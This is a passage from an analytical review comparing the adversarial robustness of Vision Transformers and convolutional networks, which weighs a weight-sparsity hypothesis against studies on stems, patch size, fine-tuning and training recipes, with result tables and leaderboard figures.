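Liu and colleagues report a sparsity ratio, which is the share of weights smaller in absolute value than 1% of the largest weight, but do not calculate b₁, b₂ or the bound for any trained network. The sparsity ratio is quite different from an ℓ1 norm. Doubling every weight doubles the norm but leaves the ratio unchanged. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) have the same ℓ1 norm, but their ratios are 0.75 and 0.

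The ratio also depends heavily on a single weight, the largest. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve and the largest is five standard deviations from zero. About 4% of the weights then fall below the threshold. If the largest weight grows tenfold and the others stay the same, the ratio rises to about 38%. *Position* (2025), a paper on measures meant to predict generalization, recommends testing such measures for this sort of fragility by making modest changes to training.

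These are the ratios for 12 of the networks after adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Architecture | Sparsity ratio | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BoTNet | 0.77 | 23.15 |
| ViTAE | 0.74 | 28.13 |
| CPVT | 0.67 | 28.47 |
| ViT | 0.65 | 29.24 |
| PVTv2 | 0.63 | 33.54 |
| CoAtNet | 0.41 | 32.17 |
| PoolFormer | 0.29 | 27.36 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.22 | 27.42 |
| CvT | 0.21 | 8.76 |
| ResNet | 0.15 | 14.32 |
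| VGG | 0.12 | 25.32 |
| WideResNet | 0.11 | 20.88 |

The ratio is clearly related to worst-case accuracy. Liu and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, but the rank correlation calculated from their figures for this report is about 0.66. It covers 19 networks and excludes Swin Transformer, because the published ratio for that network is "nan" (not a number), which usually means that a calculation failed.

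Much of that correlation comes from the difference between the six CNNs, which have ratios from 0.11 to 0.15, and the other 13 networks, which have ratios from 0.20 to 0.77. Any property that separates the two groups would correlate with accuracy in a similar way. Among the CNNs alone, the correlation is about −0.46, but their ratios are so close together that this means little. Among the other 13 networks, it is about 0.49, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance a little under one time in ten. Excluding BoTNet raises it to about 0.74.

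Individual comparisons support the hypothesis less well. MLP-Mixer and CvT have almost the same ratio, but their worst-case accuracies differ by nearly 19 points, about the same gap as between PVTv2 and ResNet. BoTNet has the highest ratio but ranks 13th in accuracy. Liu and colleagues still describe PVTv2 and CoAtNet as the sparsest networks. They say the ratio does not count exact zeros, and that these two networks have more zeros than ViT and narrower weight distributions, but they do not publish the zero counts.

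On ImageNet, the ratios were 0.95 for ViT and 0.92 for ResNet, so a convolutional network can have very sparse weights by this measure without any attention. Liu and colleagues speculate that more diverse data makes networks sparser, and note that a larger training set (n) lowers the bound. But ImageNet pictures also have far more input values (d). With ℓ2-limited weights, moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet increases the extra term in the linear bound, because the larger n divides it by about five while the larger d multiplies it by about seven.

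Comparing weights across architectures is risky in any case. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 models on CIFAR-10 with three architectures and many training settings, then checked which measures tracked the train–test robustness gap, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. For one measure based on the size of each layer's weights, τ was 0.18 across all the models and 0.37 among models with the same architecture. They conclude that weight-norm measures need a fixed architecture, whereas Liu and colleagues use sparsity to compare different architectures.

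### What happened when the team changed sparsity or attention?

Interventions should be more informative than correlations. In their most direct intervention, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ℓ1 penalties of different strengths. The best setting raised worst-case accuracy by about two points, roughly a tenth of the gain ResNet would need to match PVTv2. Clean accuracy fell as the penalty grew, and robust accuracy was very sensitive to the penalty's strength. They conclude that designers should obtain sparsity from the architecture, for example through attention layers, rather than from a training penalty. It is equally plausible that sparsity has only a small effect.

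Liu and colleagues also trained PVTv2 and CoAtNet without weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all weights a little at each step. They expected removing it to make the networks less sparse. Worst-case accuracy fell from 33.54% to 33.01% for PVTv2 and from 32.17% to 30.18% for CoAtNet. Both drops fit their hypothesis, but the one for PVTv2 could easily be chance. Weight decay is also an unreliable way to change sparsity, since shrinking every weight by the same proportion doesn't change the sparsity ratio. Liu and colleagues don't give the ratios before and after for either experiment, so we cannot tell how much sparsity changed.

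For the role of attention, the best evidence comes from CoAtNet, which has four stages that can each use convolution or attention. The team kept convolution in the first stage to save memory and varied the other three:

| Attention stages | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-ℓ1 (%) | Worst-case accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.14 | 38.68 | 27.64 |
| 1 | 78.71 | 37.19 | 26.69 |
| 2 | 77.84 | 39.88 | 29.96 |
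| 3 | 74.25 | 40.15 | 30.30 |

The version with three attention stages scored 2.7 points higher than the version with none, while the version with one scored slightly lower. Even the version without attention scored almost twice as high as ResNet's 14.32%. So about five-sixths of the difference between ResNet and the three-stage version must come from something else, such as the type of convolution block or the training settings. Liu and colleagues say that more attention stages made the weights sparser, but they give no sparsity ratios for the four versions. They show histograms of the weights inside one trained CoAtNet, where the attention weights cluster most tightly around zero and the convolution weights least. The histograms support the claim that attention layers have sparser weights, at least in that network, but they provide no evidence about whether the sparsity improves robustness.

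### Patch size and the loss landscape

Changing the patch size had a much larger effect than any of these interventions. Liu and colleagues trained PVTv2 and ViT on CIFAR-10 with three patch sizes each:

| Network | Patch width (pixels) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack-ℓ∞ (%) | PGD-ℓ1 (%) | Worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 4 | 75.99 | 38.18 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| PVTv2 | 2 | 83.80 | 44.04 | 39.63 | 31.16 |
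| PVTv2 | 1 | 87.50 | 46.58 | 24.76 | 21.10 |
| ViT | 8 | 72.39 | 35.04 | 42.61 | 30.72 |
| ViT | 4 | 78.76 | 38.00 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
| ViT | 2 | 77.37 | 37.95 | 30.15 | 23.78 |

With one-pixel patches, PVTv2 still uses attention but behaves much like a CNN. Its clean accuracy is within half a point of ResNet's, it has higher AutoAttack accuracy than any of the 20 networks in the main comparison, and its worst-case accuracy is close to WideResNet's. The fall of 12.4 points is almost two-thirds of the original gap between PVTv2 and ResNet.

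Liu and colleagues suggest that smaller patches make each pixel interact mainly with its neighbours. The network then learns the fine texture of the ℓ∞ attacks it sees in training, which helps against those attacks but not others. This is a plausible alternative to the sparsity explanation, and unlike the theorem, it accounts for the trade-off between norms. It might also explain why Swin Transformer, which restricts attention to small windows, does better than ViT under ℓ∞ and worse under the other norms. The two explanations could overlap if smaller patches also make the weights denser, but Liu and colleagues do not report sparsity ratios for the different patch sizes.

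Liu and colleagues also compared the loss landscapes of ResNet and PVTv2. A loss landscape shows how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values, and many researchers associate a flat one with good generalization. After ordinary training, PVTv2's landscape was sharper than ResNet's. Adversarial training made ResNet's sharper and PVTv2's flatter, which they think partly explains why PVTv2 generalizes better.

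Kim and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that flatness matters for robust generalization. Across their models, measures of flatness tended to correlate poorly with the train–test robustness gap, and sharper models sometimes had smaller gaps. They tested only ResNets and WideResNets under ℓ∞ attack, so flatness could still matter for unseen attacks or for Transformers, but comparing two networks is not enough to show that it does.

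## Do other experiments find the same advantage for Transformers?

Other experiments confirm that adversarially trained Vision Transformers resist unseen attacks much better than ResNets do. But attention is probably not the main reason, because newer convolutional networks of similar size close most or all of the gap. The evidence on larger networks conflicts, with a Vision Transformer clearly resisting unseen attacks better in one study and convolutional networks doing best in another that fine-tunes pretrained models.

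### A tie in one norm and a large gap in the others

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) argued in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier comparisons had been unfair. Some used a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights and a Transformer with 86 million, and trained the two differently. Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer with 22 million weights, on ImageNet. After ordinary training, both classified about 77% of clean images correctly.

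They then trained both networks on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255. DeiT-S initially reached 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 26.41% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 used the ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, while DeiT-S used GELU, which is smooth. Switching ResNet-50 to GELU raised its accuracy to 35.51%, which closed the gap.

ResNet-50 still used the SGD optimizer and light augmentation, while DeiT-S used AdamW and strong augmentation. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, and the usual CNN recipe cut DeiT-S's accuracy under PGD from 40.3% to 31.9%, about the same as the original ResNet-50's. Bai and colleagues therefore found a tie between two networks that were each trained with a recipe adapted to them.

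Bai and colleagues did not test ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) later tested their models against both. It labels the Transformer ViT-S because DeiT-S has the same architecture. The table also includes ConvNeXt-T, a modernized ResNet without attention, which Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal had trained. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack.

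| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.4 | 35.5 | 18.2 | 3.9 |
| ViT-S | 66.6 | 36.6 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 71.6 | 44.4 | 45.3 | 21.8 |

Bai and colleagues were right about ℓ∞, and Liu and colleagues were right that a Transformer can do much better than a ResNet in unseen norms. The test also removes some of the doubt raised by the 2023 study's weak ℓ1 attack, because Singh and colleagues used the stronger ℓ1 version of AutoAttack and still found an 18-point gap. However, Singh and colleagues used much smaller attack budgets, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1, compared with the 2023 study's 8 and 1,600 for ImageNette images of the same size.

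ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, matches ViT-S in ℓ1 and beats it by four points in ℓ2, so the weakness in unseen norms may be specific to ResNet rather than common to all CNNs. But ConvNeXt-T's training recipe was different, so a fair test has to train Transformers and CNNs the same way.

### What happens when the first layers change?

Singh and colleagues ran such a test with three networks of 22 to 29 million weights. ConvNeXt-T processes the image on a grid that gets coarser in stages, as ResNet does. ViT-S divides the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and keeps the same grid throughout. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S also keeps this grid but uses convolutions where ViT-S uses attention, so comparing these two comes close to isolating the effect of attention.

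They trained each network with two kinds of stem. The stem is the first layers of a network, which turn pixels into features for the rest of it. A patch stem cuts the image into separate patches and converts each one into features in a single step. A convolutional stem produces a feature grid of the same size through several layers of small, overlapping filters. Replacing one with the other adds at most about 3% to the number of weights in these networks.

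In the basic setting, the networks started from random weights and trained for 50 epochs on ℓ∞ attacks, with random crops as the only augmentation. The full recipe started from weights that had already gone through ordinary ImageNet training, added heavy augmentation and lasted 300 epochs. These are the accuracies under attack, in per cent:

| Network | Stem | ℓ∞, basic | ℓ2, basic | ℓ1, basic | ℓ∞, full | ℓ2, full | ℓ1, full |
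|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | patch | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | patch | 31.7 | 20.8 | 4.0 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 33.5 | 40.0 | 23.8 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| ViT-S | patch | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | convolutional | 34.4 | 39.2 | 20.4 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

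With patch stems and basic training, attention seems to matter a lot. ViT-S and isotropic ConvNeXt-S perform almost equally against ℓ∞ attacks, but ViT-S leads by 14.7 points against ℓ2 attacks and 11.1 against ℓ1. On its own, this comparison would probably lead to the same conclusion as Liu and colleagues' study.

ViT-S's lead over isotropic ConvNeXt-S disappears if both networks get a convolutional stem. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has no attention, then does slightly better in both unseen norms. The lead also disappears if both networks keep their patch stems but start from pretrained weights. This change alone raised isotropic ConvNeXt-S's ℓ1 accuracy from 4.0% to 17.0%, while ViT-S's fell from 15.1% to 12.6%. With the full recipe, all three patch-stem networks are within about 1.5 percentage points of one another in each unseen norm.

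At this size, attention helps only in some combinations of stem and training. The stem has a more consistent effect. For ConvNeXt-T in the basic setting, the convolutional stem raised ℓ2 robustness by 11.3 points and ℓ1 robustness by 9.8, but ℓ∞ robustness by only half a point, so a test of ℓ∞ robustness alone would have shown almost none of this benefit.

The stem can't explain the 2023 ranking by itself either. PVTv2, CoAtNet and CvT all start with overlapping convolutions in their standard designs, yet PVTv2 and CoAtNet led on CIFAR-10 while CvT came last.

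### Why do larger Vision Transformers still lead?

Singh and colleagues also trained larger networks, with 87 to 89 million weights. After 250 epochs, ViT-B with a convolutional stem had slightly lower accuracy than the corresponding ConvNeXt-B under ℓ∞ attacks (54.7% versus 56.1%), but higher accuracy under ℓ2 attacks (56.3% versus 49.1%) and ℓ1 attacks (32.1% versus 23.3%). They conclude that neither design is better overall, since ConvNeXt is better in the training norm and ViT generalizes better to the other norms.

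This is the best evidence in their study for a Transformer advantage, but ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B differ in more than attention. ViT-B keeps one coarse grid throughout, while ConvNeXt-B starts with a fine grid and makes it coarser. An isotropic ConvNeXt of the same size, which would also keep one grid, would help separate the effect of attention from that of the grid, but the study includes only a small one. That small network beats ConvNeXt-T under ℓ1 attacks when both have convolutional stems, so the coarse grid may account for part of ViT-B's lead.

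Swin Transformer also uses attention, but it shrinks its grid in stages. Singh and colleagues tested a Swin-B and a ConvNeXt-B that Chang Liu and colleagues, a separate team, had trained for the same number of epochs. Swin-B led by only 3.2 points in ℓ2 accuracy and 2.7 in ℓ1 accuracy. Its ℓ1 accuracy of 23.9% is much closer to ConvNeXt-B's than to ViT-B's. This suggests that attention helps, but less than the comparison between ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B implies.

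The benefit of convolutional stems is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' patch-size experiment, in which smaller patches reduced accuracy in unseen norms. A convolutional stem also starts by processing small neighbourhoods of pixels, but it improves accuracy in those norms. When Singh and colleagues reduced the width of the first filters in a two-layer ConvNeXt-T stem from seven pixels to three, ℓ1 accuracy rose from 18.7% to 27.7%.

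The two results may be compatible, because smaller patches also give the network a finer grid, while a convolutional stem leaves ViT-S with the same 14 by 14 grid. The coarseness of the grid could therefore matter more than the size of the first filters.

One of the ViT-S experiments fits this idea. A stem that shrank the image faster raised ℓ1 accuracy from 27.0% to 33.2% and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 43.3% to 39.3%, much the same trade-off as with larger patches in the 2023 study. But none of these experiments varied the grid and the filters separately, and Singh and colleagues do not settle why the convolutional stem helps. A theory paper, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), describes earlier comparisons, including Bai and colleagues', as largely empirical, with no analysis of what attention does during adversarial training.

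### Fine-tuning favours convolutional networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares architectures after fine-tuning, which means further training a network that has already learned from another dataset. The researchers fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks, called backbones, on six small datasets, including photographs of flowers, cars and aircraft. They used two kinds of adversarial training, both with ℓ∞ attacks, and three fine-tuning procedures, for a total of 1,440 configurations. They measured each configuration's accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions and under AutoAttack in three norms, which gave 7,200 measurements.

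The best configuration was a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on the large ImageNet-22k dataset and fine-tuned with TRADES for 50 epochs. Its accuracy averaged 66% across the six datasets and five kinds of test. Two differently pretrained versions of CoAtNet-2, a hybrid, came second and third. The best pure attention network came sixth, and a convolutional network came first on each of the six datasets.

However, some convolutional networks did much worse than ConvNeXt. ResNet-50 with ordinary pretraining came 64th and 65th out of 80, just ahead of a ViT-S. Swin-B, an attention network, did well. With the same pretraining data and TRADES, it came eighth and ConvNeXt-B fifth, though Swin-B had the higher average accuracy. The original ViT design did much worse. A ViT-B with ordinary ImageNet-22k pretraining came 52nd with TRADES, while the ConvNeXt-B with the same kind of pretraining came first.

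Some of the backbones were adversarially trained models from Singh and colleagues' study. After fine-tuning with TRADES, their ConvNeXt-B ranked ninth and their ViT-B 41st, although ViT-B had done better against unseen attacks in ImageNet. The overall ranking also includes clean accuracy, ℓ∞ attacks and corruptions, so it does not directly contradict the earlier result, but it shows that a large Vision Transformer's advantage may not carry over to a small dataset.

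Hybrids were the most consistent across the different tests. For each dataset, the researchers averaged the rank correlations between every pair of tests, which gave 0.871 for hybrids, 0.816 for attention networks and 0.740 for convolutional networks. These scores don't measure how much accuracy falls. If every network in a group lost 40 points under ℓ1 and their order stayed the same, the group would still get a perfect score for that pair of tests.

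The scores therefore support Liu and colleagues only loosely. ℓ∞ results seem to predict other results better among hybrids than among CNNs, but the scores aren't evidence that hybrids lose less accuracy under unseen attacks. The hybrid group is also small, with six of the 40 backbones.

Fine-tuning and training from scratch could plausibly give different rankings. A network that starts from random weights has to learn to recognize objects and resist attacks at the same time. This may be particularly hard for a Vision Transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a CNN. A pretrained network already has useful features, and fine-tuning may change them only moderately. The datasets here have between 1,020 and 6,922 training images, so pretraining matters a great deal. Singh and colleagues' results for isotropic ConvNeXt-S show how much pretraining can affect robustness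 to unseen attacks, even when the dataset stays the same.

### Should every network get the same training?

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* criticizes earlier benchmarks, including Liu and colleagues' study and *RobustART*, for using the same hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) for all networks. The criticism is slightly too strong, since Liu and colleagues used a lower learning rate for some Transformers and retrained four networks under settings closer to optimal. But they did use the same settings for most of the 20 networks in their ranking.

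The argument for a shared training recipe is that it isolates the effect of architecture. If each network has its own recipe, a difference in robustness could come from the recipe or from the effort spent finding it. Bai and colleagues' work shows the value of using the same setup, since an apparent advantage for Transformers in ℓ∞ disappeared with a change of activation function.

Training two architectures with the same recipe can still favour one of them. Singh and colleagues compared two networks with convolutional stems, using the same settings for both, at different levels of weight decay. At 0.5, ViT-S had higher ℓ∞ robust accuracy than ConvNeXt-T, by 37.2% to 27.5%. At 0.05, ConvNeXt-T was ahead by 47.5% to 44.0%.

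More recent work suggests that standard adversarial training often suits Transformers poorly. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that ViT-B/16 did worse under every method tested, including TRADES. It attributes this to noisy gradients, which make damaging changes harder to find during training, and concludes that Transformers need specially adapted methods. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) also describes Vision Transformers as more fragile in adversarial training and often needing a gradual start and careful augmentation. If so, a shared training recipe could understate what Transformers can do, whereas Liu and colleagues' choice of AdamW could have helped the Transformers in their study.

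Tuning each network individually also introduces biases. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* limited the hyperparameter search to 140 minutes of computing per configuration, so slower networks got fewer trials. The search also minimized the training loss, which depends on ℓ∞ attacks, and settings that work well against those attacks can work poorly against attacks in other norms. In the 2023 study, WideResNet's ℓ1 accuracy fell by 41 points under the supposedly better recipe.

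Singh and colleagues avoid some of these problems by training each architecture with the same series of recipes. An advantage that persisted across all of them would be good evidence for an effect of architecture. For small networks, the convolutional stem's advantage in unseen norms persisted, but the advantage of attention did not.

### Which architectures lead RobustBench?

The top-ranked architecture on public leaderboards varies by dataset. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a WideResNet ranks first, with 73.71% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks after training with 300 million extra synthetic images. The highest-ranked network with attention, XCiT-L12, is 44th with 57.58%. A WideResNet also leads on CIFAR-100, with 42.66%.

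*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a Transformer, a Swin-L with 62.12% AutoAttack accuracy, as the most robust of 30 models on ImageNet. The Swin-L uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. Its true accuracy under attack may be lower, because an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced a WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.28% to 73.10%.

These rankings do not contradict the 2023 study. They cover ℓ∞ attacks, under which Liu and colleagues also found that CNNs did well on CIFAR-10, and do not give the same models' accuracy under ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks. They also compare the best models that teams have submitted, which differ greatly in size and amount of training data. The rankings are not a guide to the newest designs either, since Bunzel found no model on RobustBench from after 2024.
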